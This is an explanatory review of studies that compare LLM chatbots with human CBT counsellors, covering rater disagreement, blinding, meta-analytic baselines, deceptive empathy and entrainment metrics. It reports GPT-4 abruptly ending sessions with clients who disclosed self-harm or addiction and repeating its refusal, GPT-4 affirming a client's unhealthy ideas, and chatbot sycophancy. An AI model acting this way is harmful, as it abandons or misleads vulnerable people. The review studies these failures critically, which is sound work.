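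The counsellor's pregnancy may have made the client more willing to talk, but someone without that shared experience could also have asked the useful question, whether the child was new. A line in the system prompt telling the model to ask about recent changes at home might have been enough in this case, though a prompt can only cover cues that its author anticipated.

The psychologists admired how the peer counsellors handled culture. In what seems to be the same session, the counsellor told the client that her husband, too, came from a culture that expected him to provide. One psychologist called the conversation about culture impressive, "especially because it was organic and unforced". Another session is a clearer example of adjusting the therapy to a client's culture. The counsellor helped the client find new thoughts that respected the client's religious and cultural background, and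 had the client repeat the chosen thought several times. The psychologist ranked it among the best sessions reviewed so far.

### Small talk and structure

The peer counsellors chatted with clients and talked about themselves. One client kept declining to meet friends and felt that the friends now saw this as untrustworthy. The counsellor replied that they had been in a similar situation and knew how bad it felt. A psychologist commenting on a session of this kind wrote that self-disclosure had won the counsellor a "tremendous amount of credibility and buy-in", and judged it more compelling than CBT techniques alone.

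The same looseness also led to bad sessions. One counsellor took a break to feed a neighbour's dog. Another introduced the "inner child", which a psychologist called outdated, and used it to encourage thoughts the psychologist considered harmful. Some human sessions scored above 55 out of 66 and others below 25.

Nearly all of GPT-4's sessions scored between 30 and 50, and one comment described them as "more consistent, more mediocre care". The psychologists found the sessions organised and focused on CBT, and liked how GPT-4 explained the method and reframed negative thoughts.

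The two psychologists' main complaint was that GPT-4 lectured. It told clients which thinking error they had made without helping them look for it, and proposed a solution without asking for their ideas. It also summarised nearly everything a client wrote, apparently without separating the important parts from the trivial ones. Both psychologists noted the absence of guided discovery, which is supposed to prevent this kind of lecturing.

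The published paper also includes three thoughts that both human and LLM counsellors classified, and their labels did not overlap for any of them. For "I will never be enough to find love", the human counsellor chose black-and-white thinking and the LLM counsellor chose blaming. The human label looks better. For "It's too late to study for an exam", the human counsellor chose a control fallacy and a "should" statement, while the LLM counsellor chose labelling, and it is less obvious who was right. Across sessions, Iftikhar and colleagues found that the LLM counsellor repeatedly classified quite different thoughts as black-and-white thinking.

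Word counts help clarify the complaint about lecturing. GPT-4 sent 1,145 messages averaging 52 words, and the peer counsellors sent 2,403 averaging about 26, so their totals were similar, at about 60,000 and 62,000 words. Because GPT-4 wrote in larger blocks, clients had fewer chances to object or change the subject. Part of the difference in message length arises because people who text often split one thought across several messages, while an LLM normally sends one reply per turn.

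One pair of summaries shows both styles at their best. A client had quarrelled with his or her father about money. GPT-4 summarised the event, the thought that the father was unfairly controlling, the frustration and the lashing out. It then asked the client whether the summary was accurate, which counts towards the Feedback item on the CTRS. The peer counsellor also described what followed the shouting. The client would think "I can't communicate normally with my family", feel regret, and behave in ways that kept the quarrels going. This second thought is arguably the better one to work on, and GPT-4's summary left it out.

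### When clients disclosed self-harm or drug use

Two of the 27 clients raised problems that a peer counsellor is not trained to treat. One brought up depression and self-harm, and the other was struggling with addiction and isolation. GPT-4 abruptly ended both sessions. In one, it wrote that it could not provide the help the client needed and recommended a mental health professional or a trusted person. When the client answered that there was no therapist "or anyone really" and asked to keep talking, GPT-4 sent the same message again.

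Psychologist 2 wrote that this session had probably harmed the client, who had been describing rejection and abandonment and then experienced both during it. Both psychologists wanted GPT-4 to explain its limits kindly and give the number of a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, rather than try to treat the problem.

The peer counsellors did not end such sessions, but some of what they wrote was also dangerous. One normalised self-harm as a common response to stress. With another client, the counsellor blamed the client's burden on the way society is set up, and later, when the client said that weed was "the only thing that helps", replied that this made sense. Psychologist 1 thought that this excused the drug use and reinforced the client's hopelessness. The psychologist thought a better reply would have reflected back that the client sounded deeply depressed and could not see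 a way out, without agreeing with the client's conclusion.

GPT-4 also made that mistake with a client who seemed out of touch with reality, agreeing with the client and reinforcing their unhealthy ideas. With some other vulnerable clients, it was too cautious.

A handful of sessions cannot show which kind of counsellor is safer, and the refusals are the finding most likely to be out of date. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company now designs ChatGPT to provide crisis resources, connect people with someone they trust, and recognise risk that builds up over a conversation. OpenAI has also said it is adding emotional reliance on AI, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety tests for new models. These are OpenAI's intentions for ChatGPT, and a counsellor that someone else builds on one of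 its models would need its own tests.

### Two psychologists, opposite scores

The first preprint reports the psychologists' scores separately. The table gives the totals and five of the 11 items, with the human average first in each cell and GPT-4's second.

| CTRS item | Psychologist 1 | Psychologist 2 | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 3.41 / 3.33 | 2.37 / 3.93 | .51 / .58 |
| Understanding | 4.15 / 3.59 | 3.41 / 4.33 | .10 / .47 |
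| Interpersonal Effectiveness | 4.22 / 3.15 | 2.70 / 4.11 | .40 / .79 |
| Collaboration | 3.85 / 2.78 | 3.26 / 4.07 | .25 / .23 |
| Guided Discovery | 3.74 / 2.30 | 2.89 / 3.74 | .66 / .60 |
| **Total out of 66** | **42.07 / 33.85** | **28.78 / 42.11** | **.50 / .70** |

On average, Psychologist 1 rated the peer counsellors above the competence threshold of 40 and GPT-4 below it, while Psychologist 2 did the reverse. Averaging the two psychologists' scores puts GPT-4 ahead, at about 38.0 to 35.4, but it also puts both below the threshold, which neither psychologist did. They disagreed just as much when choosing within each pair. Psychologist 2 preferred GPT-4 in 74% of pairs and the human in 4%, while Psychologist 1 preferred the human in 55%.

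Psychologist 2 scored the humans 13 points lower than Psychologist 1 did, and GPT-4 eight points higher, so the gap does not come from one rater being harsher on both. The ICCs cannot show this reversal because the researchers computed them separately for the human and GPT-4 sessions. The .70 for GPT-4's totals measures how far the psychologists agreed about GPT-4's sessions, not whether they agreed that GPT-4 was better or worse than a person.

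Some of that agreement may also come from the sessions that GPT-4 cut short. If both psychologists gave those sessions very low scores, the wider spread would raise the ICC even if they agreed poorly about the rest. This might help explain the surprisingly high .79 for Interpersonal Effectiveness. For the human sessions, agreement was close to zero on Understanding (.10) and slightly negative on Application of CBT Techniques.

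Psychologist 1 scored the humans higher on all 11 items, and Psychologist 2 scored GPT-4 higher on all 11. These scores don't fit easily with their written comments, which described distinct strengths on each side. Psychologist 1 gave the chatty peer counsellors a slight edge even on Agenda. Psychologist 2 scored GPT-4 higher on Guided Discovery, although both psychologists had commented that GPT-4's sessions lacked it. The scoring looks like the halo effect that Young and Beck warned about.

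The psychologists' general preferences are fairly clear from their comments. Psychologist 2 called one human session "disorganized and hectic", while Psychologist 1 called the counsellor in it "extraordinarily collaborative". When GPT-4 gave a long explanation, Psychologist 1 considered it a lecture, while Psychologist 2 thought it applied CBT well. The two practise in the same office, which the researchers had hoped would limit differences in perspective, but evidently it did not. Neither psychologist seems to have had the kind of calibration that Affrunti and Creed's raters completed before they started.

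### The rater who guessed

The researchers removed the labels from the sessions so that the psychologists would not know who had written them. Psychologist 2 later told them that the lack of self-disclosure had made it possible to infer which sessions were AI, and that they had concentrated on other aspects of Interpersonal Effectiveness because it would be "unfair to rate AI on warmth".

The decision was considerate, but it removed from the score one of the main things the study set out to compare. Psychologist 1 prioritised warmth and genuineness on this item, while Psychologist 2 prioritised confidence and professionalism, and the preprint reports both ratings as Interpersonal Effectiveness. Averaged across the two psychologists, GPT-4 scored slightly higher than the peer counsellors, 3.63 to 3.46. Yet both psychologists agreed that the human sessions had much more warmth, empathy and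 shared understanding, so a reader who saw only the scores would get the direction of the empathy gap wrong.

But the decision explains only a little of the reversal in the totals. Interpersonal Effectiveness accounts for about 1.4 points of Psychologist 2's 13-point preference for GPT-4, and the rest is spread over the other ten items.

The blinding was weak. The psychologists knew from the form for comparing each pair that one session was human and the other AI, so they only had to work out which was which, and GPT-4's long messages made that easy. The form for comments suggested that they note what seemed most different from what a human might ask. One psychologist wrote that a lack of genuine empathy in response to sadness was one of the "biggest giveaways" of an AI, and that AI can basically never portray empathy because it cannot feel it. But an observer scale measures expressed empathy,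 which depends on the words. A rater who believes that no AI can show empathy may mark down a reply that would have scored well if a person had written it. Knowing the source could bias the scores up or down, and in this study it may have done both.

### From the first preprint to the published paper

In the June 2025 preprint, three psychologists rated the peer counsellors higher than GPT-4 on Understanding (4.4 to 3.4) and Collaboration (4.12 to 2.9). In the first preprint, GPT-4 scored slightly higher than the counsellors on Understanding (3.96 to 3.78) and slightly lower on Collaboration (3.43 to 3.56).

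A third rater could have produced this change alone only by favouring the peer counsellors much more strongly than the first two did. If the first two psychologists' scores stayed the same and the new figures are plain averages of all three, the third gave the peer counsellors about 5.6 out of 6 for Understanding and GPT-4 about 2.3. That is a gap of more than three points, while neither of the other raters had a gap of even one. Otherwise, the scoring changed in some other way between versions. In both cases, the lead on Understanding switched because of the raters or the scoring, since the transcripts were the same.

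The published paper leaves out CTRS scores and relies on the psychologists' comments and the peer counsellors' observations. This seems the right choice, because the psychologists agreed more in their comments than in their scores, for instance that the humans were warmer and that GPT-4 lacked guided discovery. However, comments do not show how large or frequent a difference is. The scores in the two preprints are still useful as evidence about the CTRS, because they show what can happen when experienced clinicians apply it, without joint calibration, to two counsellors with very different styles. They are not reliable evidence of the size of the gap between GPT-4 and a peer counsellor.

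### What fixed client messages leave out

The clients in the GPT-4 sessions never saw GPT-4's replies, so they could not react to them, correct misunderstandings or say whether they felt understood. The study therefore measures only expressed empathy, not perceived empathy or whether anyone got better.

The design also created some of the behaviour that the psychologists criticised. They complained that GPT-4 became passive "when clients failed to answer direct questions", but the clients had been answering a peer counsellor's questions, and the researchers' light edits could not always hide this. It was also difficult for GPT-4 to appear collaborative when the clients' replies were already written.

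Other features of the design helped GPT-4. Some of the clients' messages were frank because a human had spent half an hour earning their trust, and GPT-4 received these messages without having to earn it. Researchers were also on hand to correct GPT-4's misreadings. In a live session, those misreadings might have annoyed the client or ended the conversation. Iftikhar and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations would probably have diverged from the transcripts, but they accepted this to avoid exposing people in distress to an untested counsellor. We cannot tell from the transcripts whether the design helped or hurt GPT-4 overall.

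The choice of human sessions may have helped the humans. All 27 were ones that both client and counsellor had agreed to make public, and people are probably less willing to publish a session that went badly. (Some bad ones got through, as the dog and the inner child show.)

The humans in the study were peer counsellors, so it does not compare GPT-4 with a licensed therapist. The scores do not allow an indirect comparison either, because the two psychologists' ratings lead to opposite conclusions. The community clinicians studied by Goldberg and colleagues averaged 38.8 six months after their CBT training. Psychologist 1's average would place the peer counsellors above those clinicians, and Psychologist 2's would place them ten points below.

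### Whether machine self-disclosure is deceptive

Although self-disclosure helped the human counsellors so much, Psychologist 1 objected that it would "necessarily be deceptive" for an LLM, because an AI has no self to refer to. In the panic-attack session, for example, if GPT-4 had written that it and its husband were expecting a little girl, the statement would have been false whether or not GPT-4 is conscious, and the client might have confided in it because of that falsehood.

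Iftikhar and colleagues extend the argument to ordinary phrases of sympathy such as "I hear you" and "I understand", which they believe create a false sense of emotional connection. They class these replies as deceptive empathy, one of the five themes in their list of ethical violations. The first preprint applies the same reasoning even to "I'm sorry that happened". Clients who take such phrases at face value may expect an understanding that the system cannot provide, and may come to depend on it. A sudden refusal like the ones GPT-4 gave would then hurt them more.

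The best reply is that deception depends on what the listener ends up believing. Passengers who hear a recorded apology for a late train do not think that the recording feels regret. A client who knows that the counsellor is software can likewise read "I'm sorry that happened" as politeness, and may find it kinder than silence. On this view, stock phrases deceive only the clients who come away thinking that something cares about them, and the number who do cannot be determined from the transcripts. The reply does not justify the invented pregnancy, which would deceive clients who did not know that the counsellor was software and seem absurd to those who did.

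The psychologists criticised GPT-4 for lacking warmth and self-disclosure, but the same research team treats much of the wording that would convey them as an ethical violation in an LLM counsellor. Psychologist 1 suggested an approach used by therapists who prefer not to talk about themselves. The AI could tell a student that burnout is common and that it interacts with many people who have it at this time of the school year. The claim about its interactions is doubtful if the model has no record of its other conversations. "Many students describe burnout at this time of year" would serve the same purpose and be true. Asking the father about his baby would also have shown attention without claiming any experience.

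Truthful wording does not remove the worry about dependence. Platformer reprinted a sample reply that OpenAI had offered for users who grow attached to ChatGPT. The reply has the chatbot say it is glad the user enjoys talking with it, but that it is there to add to what people provide, not to replace them. It then asks what makes these conversations easier or better than talking to people. The journalist objected to that question, which invites compliments from a user who may already be too attached.

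## Full chatbot sessions scored against human therapists

The clients in the Brown study had sent their messages to someone else, so they could not react to GPT-4. Two other studies paired a chatbot with a live client and had raters score the whole session on the CTRS. In one, a psychiatrist scored higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on most items, and raters found the chatbot's empathy generic. In the other, a chatbot scored higher than human therapists on general skills, including empathy, but lower on CBT-specific skills. Both studies found the chatbot weak at guided discovery and at fitting the therapy to the client, so they conflict less than their headline results suggest.

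### A psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 with the same patient

Acevedo, Aneja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus Human-Delivered Text-Based Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy*, had a psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each treat a person playing a patient, using the same clinical scenario. According to Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025), each session lasted 45 minutes. The psychiatrist, who was experienced in CBT, typed through Zoom's chat function without video or audio, so both sessions relied on text alone.

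The researchers sent both transcripts to 208 mental health professionals and trainees and asked them to score each therapist on the CTRS. Only 75 finished the survey. These raters did not know that either therapist was an AI, so the blinding was better than at Brown, but some still remarked that a therapist sounded like an AI program.

Of the 75 raters, 43% judged the psychiatrist very skilful and 16% judged ChatGPT-3.5 very skilful. The table shows how many gave each therapist high marks on four items. For Agenda and Feedback, a high mark is a 6.

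| CTRS item | Psychiatrist | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 52% | 28% |
| Feedback | 29% | 9% |
| Understanding | 36% | 19% |
| Guided Discovery | 24% | 12% |

The paper's abstract describes the two therapists' ratings for Understanding as similar, and the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025) repeats this, although the psychiatrist got nearly twice as many high marks. The likely reason for calling them similar is that Acevedo and colleagues set a strict significance threshold of .001, perhaps because they were testing many items at once. The p-value for Understanding was .004, which is above that threshold but well below the usual .05, so these raters probably did find the psychiatrist more understanding.

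The raters' written comments support this reading. They saw some signs of empathy in ChatGPT's session but thought it asked too few questions and failed to follow up on answers. One rater, quoted in Gratzer's *From the Editor*, complained that ChatGPT made many suggestions about mindfulness but never explained how the patient could fit them into daily life. This is partly a complaint about empathy, since a counsellor who understood how the patient lived would have had a better idea of what to suggest. About five raters (7%) thought the human psychiatrist stuck to the agenda too rigidly and so missed chances to address the patient's needs.

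Most of the raters were not practising clinicians. Gratzer reports that 72% were medical or allied health students and 3%, or about two people, were psychiatrists. Only 63% called themselves very or somewhat familiar with CBT. They were therefore far less expert than Affrunti and Creed's raters.

A bigger limitation is that each side had only one therapist, one case and one transcript. Seventy-five raters can establish quite firmly that one transcript is better than another, but not that the psychiatrist's next session would also beat ChatGPT's. The p-values do not help, because they reflect the number of raters, not sessions. The same therapist's CTRS totals vary so much from session to session that another patient, or a second run of ChatGPT-3.5 with the same patient, might have given a much smaller gap or a larger one.

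Acevedo and colleagues accept that their results do not generalise to all AI-based therapy. ChatGPT-3.5 was also old when the paper came out in August 2025. Gratzer notes that ChatGPT had already reached version 5 by then.

### Sixty-five students and a chatbot with a timekeeper

Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, collected many more sessions, one with a chatbot for each of 65 university students with mild to moderate distress. According to Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, the students came in person for 30 minutes and exchanged an average of 49 messages with the chatbot about problems such as presentation anxiety, occasional worrying and perfectionism. For safety, the researchers excluded anyone with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder.

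Dolan does not name the language model, so it is unclear how many generations separate it from ChatGPT-3.5. The researchers hosted the model locally, which suggests that its weights can be downloaded and that it is probably not ChatGPT.

Herbener and colleagues used a second model to monitor the chatbot's conversation in the background. It checked the elapsed time and the current context, and guided the chatbot from establishing a connection to conceptualising the problem, then to an intervention, and finally to a polite close. With only a fixed prompt such as HELPERT, the LLM has to determine when to move to the next phase. LLMs are poorly placed to do this because they can't track how much time has passed unless that information is supplied as text. One might sympathise for 25 minutes, or offer a technique after three messages.

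*CCD-CBT* (2026) describes a similar system whose control agent moves the session through identification, assessment, intervention and summary. The agent also updates a reconstruction of the client's beliefs and passes it to the model playing the therapist. Dolan mentions no such record in Herbener and colleagues' chatbot, whose second model seems to have mainly kept track of time.

Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the CTRS. The chatbot's adjusted mean was 38.1, just under the competence threshold of 40, which 30 of its 65 sessions reached. Arthur Herbener told Dolan that the researchers were surprised by how much the chatbot's skill varied between sessions.

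The chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills, such as, in Dolan's examples, communicating empathy, validating the user's feelings and fostering collaboration. The chatbot had trouble identifying key beliefs, guiding users to their own discoveries, and adapting its interventions to the person. It did worse overall, so its shortfall on the CBT-specific items was probably larger than its lead on general skills.

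A session with Ruth, the dental receptionist, could easily follow the CBT protocol on time and still miss her main worry. The chatbot expresses sympathy about the double booking, and after ten minutes the second model moves it on to an intervention. It helps her reframe "I made a mistake", competently and kindly, but never asks the question that would bring out the thought that keeps her awake, "She's finally noticed I can't do this job". Ruth therefore goes on eating lunch in her car. According to Herbener, chatbots show promise in adhering to the protocol but may struggle to adapt it to different individuals.

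### How the comparison with human therapists works

No human therapist saw the 65 students. Herbener and colleagues instead made an indirect comparison, which means comparing two groups that were never tested together. They reviewed 18 studies in which raters had scored human therapists on the same scale, and used a meta-analysis to combine the results into one average, 40.3. (The overall comparison uses 17 of the studies.) They then expressed the difference between the chatbot and this human average as an effect size, d:

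d = (chatbot's mean − human mean) / standard deviation

The difference is 38.1 − 40.3 = −2.2 points, and the reported d is −0.296, so the standard deviation must be about 7.4 points. Multiplying the other reported effect sizes by this figure roughly converts them into points on the scale.

| Human studies compared | Number of studies | d | Chatbot's position, in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
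| All | 17 | −0.296 | 2.2 lower | .020 |
| High methodological quality | 6 | −0.083 | about 0.6 lower | .506 |
| Medium quality | 5 | +0.516 | about 3.8 higher | < .001 |

The same 65 chatbot sessions score significantly worse than human therapy, about the same, or significantly better, depending on which human studies they are compared with.

Eleven of the 17 studies were of high or medium quality, and the human therapists have no significant lead in either group. Their overall lead must therefore come mostly from the other six studies, presumably of lower quality. If every study counted equally, the therapists in those six would have averaged about 47, compared with about 39 in the high-quality studies and 34 in the medium-quality ones. These figures are rough because a meta-analysis usually weights its studies unequally. Still, the human averages differ by around 13 points between groups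 of studies, which is too much for them to be a reliable baseline for judging a gap of 2.2.

The comparison with the high-quality studies does not establish whether the chatbot was worse than human therapists or equally good, so Dolan's claim that the gap disappeared there is too strong. With 65 sessions and a d of −0.083, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4 points below the human average to 1.2 points above it, a range that includes the 2.2-point deficit from the overall comparison.

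Even that interval is probably too narrow. If the human average were a known, fixed number, the test statistic would be d multiplied by the square root of the number of sessions:

−0.296 × √65 = −2.39, which gives p = .020

−0.083 × √65 = −0.67, which gives p = .506

Both p-values match the reported ones exactly, so the tests seem to have treated the human average as free of error. But it is an estimate from a handful of studies whose results differ. Allowing for that uncertainty would weaken the finding that the chatbot was significantly worse overall, and would widen the range of plausible gaps in the comparison with the six best studies.

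### What could bias the comparison

A gap of 2.2 points averages 0.2 points on each of the 11 items, so fairly small differences between the studies could create or hide it. If the graduate students who rated the chatbot were half a point more generous per item than the raters of the human therapists, the chatbot would gain 5.5 points. Herbener told Dolan that differing norms among raters could have biased the measurements in this way. Averaging over many human studies would not remove such a bias, because all the chatbot's scores come from one team.

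The clients differed too. A student who worries about giving presentations is probably easier to treat than many of the patients therapists see in clinical trials and community clinics, and may be more willing to cooperate. This would favour the chatbot. Dolan points out that a therapist has to adapt much more when a client is severely hopeless or at risk, and the chatbot was already weak at adapting.

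The session format probably put the chatbot at a disadvantage. It had 30 minutes, while many therapists have closer to an hour. Each client also had only one session, so there was no earlier homework to review. Homework is one of the five CBT-specific items, so the study design may explain part of the chatbot's shortfall on those items.

Raters read the chatbot's sessions as text, whereas those who score human therapists usually have recordings. The chatbot's scores therefore could not reflect tone of voice, which can make a therapist seem warm or bored. The raters also knew they were scoring an AI. They might have marked it down for that, or scored it higher because they were impressed that software could do so well.

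Studies of human therapists also differ in ways that affect their average scores. *An evaluation of the effect of an educational intervention* tested Australian social workers on video with trained actors, who all played the same mildly depressed 35-year-old woman. Two blinded reviewers scored each video, and the study set its threshold for basic competence at 39. In the University of Pennsylvania programme, described in *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, raters scored clinicians' sessions with their own clients. A clinician counted as successfully trained only after reaching 40 on one of these recordings. The average score of people who have just passed such a test will be close to 40 or above it, while the average for trainees who have not yet passed could be far lower.

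Herbener told Dolan that similar scores do not mean that chatbots and human therapists are equally effective, or even equally competent in an absolute sense.

### Other ratings of longer conversations

Other research from 2025 and 2026 supports the point on which the two studies agree, though most of it doesn't include a human therapist working under the same conditions. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked mental health professionals to judge conversations in which a chatbot helped people re-examine unhelpful thoughts. The professionals praised the chatbot's structure and its Socratic questions, the kind used in guided discovery. They rated its questioning more favourably than the CTRS raters did, but cognitive restructuring is only one technique and a narrower task than a full session.

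Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Designing an LLM-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression*, had psychotherapists rate a chatbot for behavioural activation, a part of CBT in which depressed clients plan rewarding activities. The chatbot took 48 simulated clients through seven phases. A later paper on the chatbot, *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, scores complete sessions on a scale designed for behavioural activation and comparable to those used for psychotherapists. The chatbot delivered some parts of the treatment faithfully but was weaker on others. Such a scale can identify the weak parts more precisely than the CTRS, but without human therapists' scores on it, it is unclear whether they would have trouble with the same parts.

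Scholich (2025) compared chatbots with therapists and found that the chatbots offered validation and reassurance, but gave generic interventions and too much directive advice without first asking enough questions. Acevedo and colleagues' ChatGPT session had similar problems, and the psychologists in the Brown study made similar complaints about GPT-4. A chatbot that reassures a client before finding out what is wrong could score well on warmth and still understand the client poorly.

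### Why the two studies disagree about empathy

The best-supported explanation for the difference in empathy is the choice of human comparator. Acevedo and colleagues used one psychiatrist with CBT experience, while Herbener and colleagues used an average over many therapists. A chatbot could easily be warmer than that average and less warm than this psychiatrist, in which case both studies would be right. Herbener and colleagues' own results show that changing the comparator can reverse whether the chatbot or the therapists have the higher total score. They do not show that the comparator explains the difference in empathy, because the published effect sizes for the high-quality and medium-quality studies cover only overall competence.

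Whether raters knew they were scoring an AI is a weaker explanation for the conflict. People tend to rate a text as less empathic when they know that a machine wrote it. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes an experiment with 84 graduate students in clinical psychology in which AI-written support lost its advantage on empathy once the students learned its source. This bias would have lowered the chatbot's empathy scores where raters knew it was an AI, but Herbener and colleagues' raters knew and scored it above human therapists on general skills, while Acevedo and colleagues' raters had not been told and preferred the human. Knowledge could still have helped the chatbot if raters made allowances for it, as Psychologist 2 did at Brown.

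Clients in both studies could respond to what the chatbot wrote, so fixed client messages cannot explain the conflict either. The type of client might, because one study used a person acting out a scenario and the other used students with real worries. An actor may keep to the scenario whatever the therapist says, while a student who feels understood may open up and give the chatbot more to respond to with empathy. Checking this would require testing the same chatbot with both kinds of client.

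Herbener and colleagues' newer model may partly explain the difference between the two studies' results, since ChatGPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and newer models generally follow long instructions more reliably. But a second model also steered their chatbot, and the two studies cannot separate these effects. A researcher could do so by running the same chatbot with and without the steering model, and then replacing its main model with an older one.

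The steering matters for empathy because the general skills subscale of the CTRS also covers Agenda, Feedback and Pacing. A program that tracks time and moves the session along could raise the score for Pacing, and perhaps Agenda, without making the chatbot more understanding. ChatGPT-3.5, which had no such program as far as Acevedo and colleagues describe it, trailed the psychiatrist most on Agenda and Feedback among the items in the table above. The apparent disagreement about empathy may therefore partly reflect how well each chatbot ran a session. Scores for the three empathy-related items alone would show how much of it does.

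The two groups of raters may also have given different weight to warm wording. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, 830 participants generally rated ChatGPT's short replies to couple therapy vignettes above therapists' replies, and differences in parts of speech and sentiment may partly explain the ratings. A chatbot that opens each message by validating the client produces a lot of warm wording over 30 minutes. Acevedo and colleagues' raters noticed ChatGPT's expressions of empathy but called them generic, whereas Herbener and colleagues' raters seem to have given their chatbot more credit for them. The chatbots may instead have differed in how well they understood their clients, and both groups of raters would have to score the same transcripts to distinguish the two explanations.

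Herbener raises a related concern about sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to affirm users too much. Challenging a client's beliefs is often considered important for change, but no CTRS item directly penalises a therapist for agreeing too readily. Although a rater can deduct points under Guided Discovery or Strategy for Change, the same agreeable messages may earn points for warmth. This could explain why Herbener and colleagues found high scores for general skills and low scores for CBT-specific ones.

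A direct comparison would need many therapists and clients, and would have to control what people believe about who is typing. Cordos, in *Review Reports*, describes a randomised trial that controls clients' beliefs. Young adults with anxiety received online CBT from an AI, online CBT from a human presented to them as an AI, or no treatment. Any difference in how the two therapy groups felt about their sessions could not be due to what they were told about the therapist. The trial measured anxiety, sleep and clients' own sense of benefit over four weeks. Blinded raters could score its transcripts on the CTRS to test observers' judgements of empathy in the same way.

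## Measures computed from the transcripts

Psychologist 2 in the Brown study guessed which sessions came from GPT-4 and adjusted the scoring out of fairness. Scoring by formula rules out such adjustments and gives the same transcript the same score every time, so several research teams have looked for ways to compare LLM counsellors with humans without asking a person to rate each session. These measures are useful only if they reflect something that matters to clients or clinicians, and for most of them there is little evidence of this.

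### How entrainment is calculated

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's words and phrasing. Researchers call this linguistic entrainment, and in therapy it is a plausible sign that the therapist is listening. *Using Linguistic Entrainment to Evaluate Large Language Models* (Kian, Shrestha and colleagues, University of Southern California, 2025) measures it with a distance score from *Modeling Interpersonal Linguistic Coordination in Conversations using Word Mover's Distance* (Nasir, Chakravarthula and colleagues, 2019).

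In one of the USC exchanges, a student felt insecure and rejected because recruiters had not got back to them about their resume. ChatGPT-3.5 replied that it can be frustrating not to hear from recruiters after submitting a resume, and asked what thoughts came to mind. The calculation first uses word2vec, an older language model, to turn every word into a point in space, placing words close together if they occur in similar contexts. "Recruiters" appears in both messages, so the distance between its two uses is zero. "Sent" and "submitting" are different words but should lie fairly close together.

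The next step finds the smallest average distance that the words of one message must move to reach the words of the other. If the messages were just "recruiters rejected" and "recruiters refused", and the two verbs lay 0.6 apart, one word would move 0 and the other 0.6, for an average of 0.3. The real exchange had a distance of 0.71. When Kian and colleagues swapped in a reply that ChatGPT had written to a student worried about exams, the distance rose to 1.02.

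A therapist may return to a client's word a few turns later, so the method compares each client message with several of the therapist's next messages and keeps the smallest distance. It averages these over the session, then divides by a figure for how far apart the session's messages are in general:

score = average smallest distance / (average distance within the client's messages + average within the therapist's + average between the two)

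Without the division, any conversation that stuck to one topic would look entrained. Lower scores mean more entrainment. The score would be about one third if the therapist's replies were no closer to the client's messages than any other two messages in the session are to each other.

Kian and colleagues also used language style matching, which compares how often two speakers use function words such as articles, pronouns and prepositions, regardless of topic. If prepositions make up 12% of the client's words and 8% of the counsellor's, their match on prepositions is 1 − (12 − 8) / (12 + 8) = 0.8. The final score is the average match across eight types of function word, and here a higher score means a closer match.

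### ChatGPT-3.5, therapists and Reddit users

The LLM transcripts came from 26 university students who did short CBT exercises with ChatGPT-3.5 over 15 days, some in a chat window and some with a robot that spoke the replies aloud. Kian and colleagues compared these with 39 transcripts of CBT sessions with expert therapists and 30 Reddit threads in which one untrained user helped another in a way that resembled the exercises.

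| Who was helping | Distance (lower is closer) | Style matching (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| CBT therapists | 0.291 | 0.92 |
| Reddit users | 0.314 | 0.85 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.336 | 0.76 |

ChatGPT-3.5 came last on both measures. Kian and colleagues had expected it to beat the Reddit users.

It is less clear how much of the gap reflects responsiveness. To check the distance score, the team replaced ChatGPT's replies in the first five rounds of each conversation with replies from other conversations. The average rose by only 0.011, from 0.335 to 0.346, whereas ChatGPT and the therapists differ by 0.045. Either ChatGPT-3.5 hardly adapted to the students, or most of the gap comes from other differences between the sets of transcripts. Shuffling the therapists' replies in the same way would help settle this. If their score also rose to about 0.34, the therapists were adapting to their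 clients, but if it stayed near 0.29, spoken therapy simply scores lower.

The therapists' transcripts also came from full spoken sessions, while the students typed during short exercises. Word percentages from short texts are noisy, so two short texts will match less well in style by chance alone. The Reddit threads were hand-picked from a pool of 683 that had to include a long exchange between the same two people, and strangers who keep replying to each other are probably getting on well.

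The settings for ChatGPT-3.5 may also have affected the result. Kian and colleagues set both of OpenAI's repetition penalties to 2, the maximum. These penalties make a model less likely to reuse a word, even a common one like "you" or "the", which is a serious disadvantage on a test of function words. The result therefore describes ChatGPT-3.5 with unusual settings, and even with ordinary settings it would be weak evidence about the models of 2026.

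### Does closer wording help the client?

Kian and colleagues base their case for entrainment on self-disclosure. Students with more entrained conversations revealed more private facts and feelings, and participated more actively. Style matching accounted for 72% of the variation in how actively students participated, which is suspiciously high. Part of the link probably comes from the labelling, because the annotators labelled short answers such as "I guess" as passive, and answers that short contain hardly any function words to match. A talkative student also gives the model more words to pick up, so disclosure may produce entrainment as much as the other way round.

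The main check of the distance score against human judgement comes from addiction counselling. In 145 sessions, Nasir and colleagues found a correlation of −.26 between the distance and observers' ratings of the therapist's empathy. The correlation is in the expected direction but weak, accounting for about 7% of the variation. It appeared only for the therapist's movement towards the client's wording, and the client's movement towards the therapist had no detectable relation to empathy.

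A few studies have looked at whether style matching is linked to outcomes. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) reports that earlier work on human therapy linked closer matching to less distress after treatment. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025) found that Afghan women who chatted with GPT-4 had larger drops in anxiety and depression when their style and the chatbot's matched more closely, though the chats were not CBT. The chatbot's instructions might explain this link, because the version instructed to listen supportively had both closer matching and better results.

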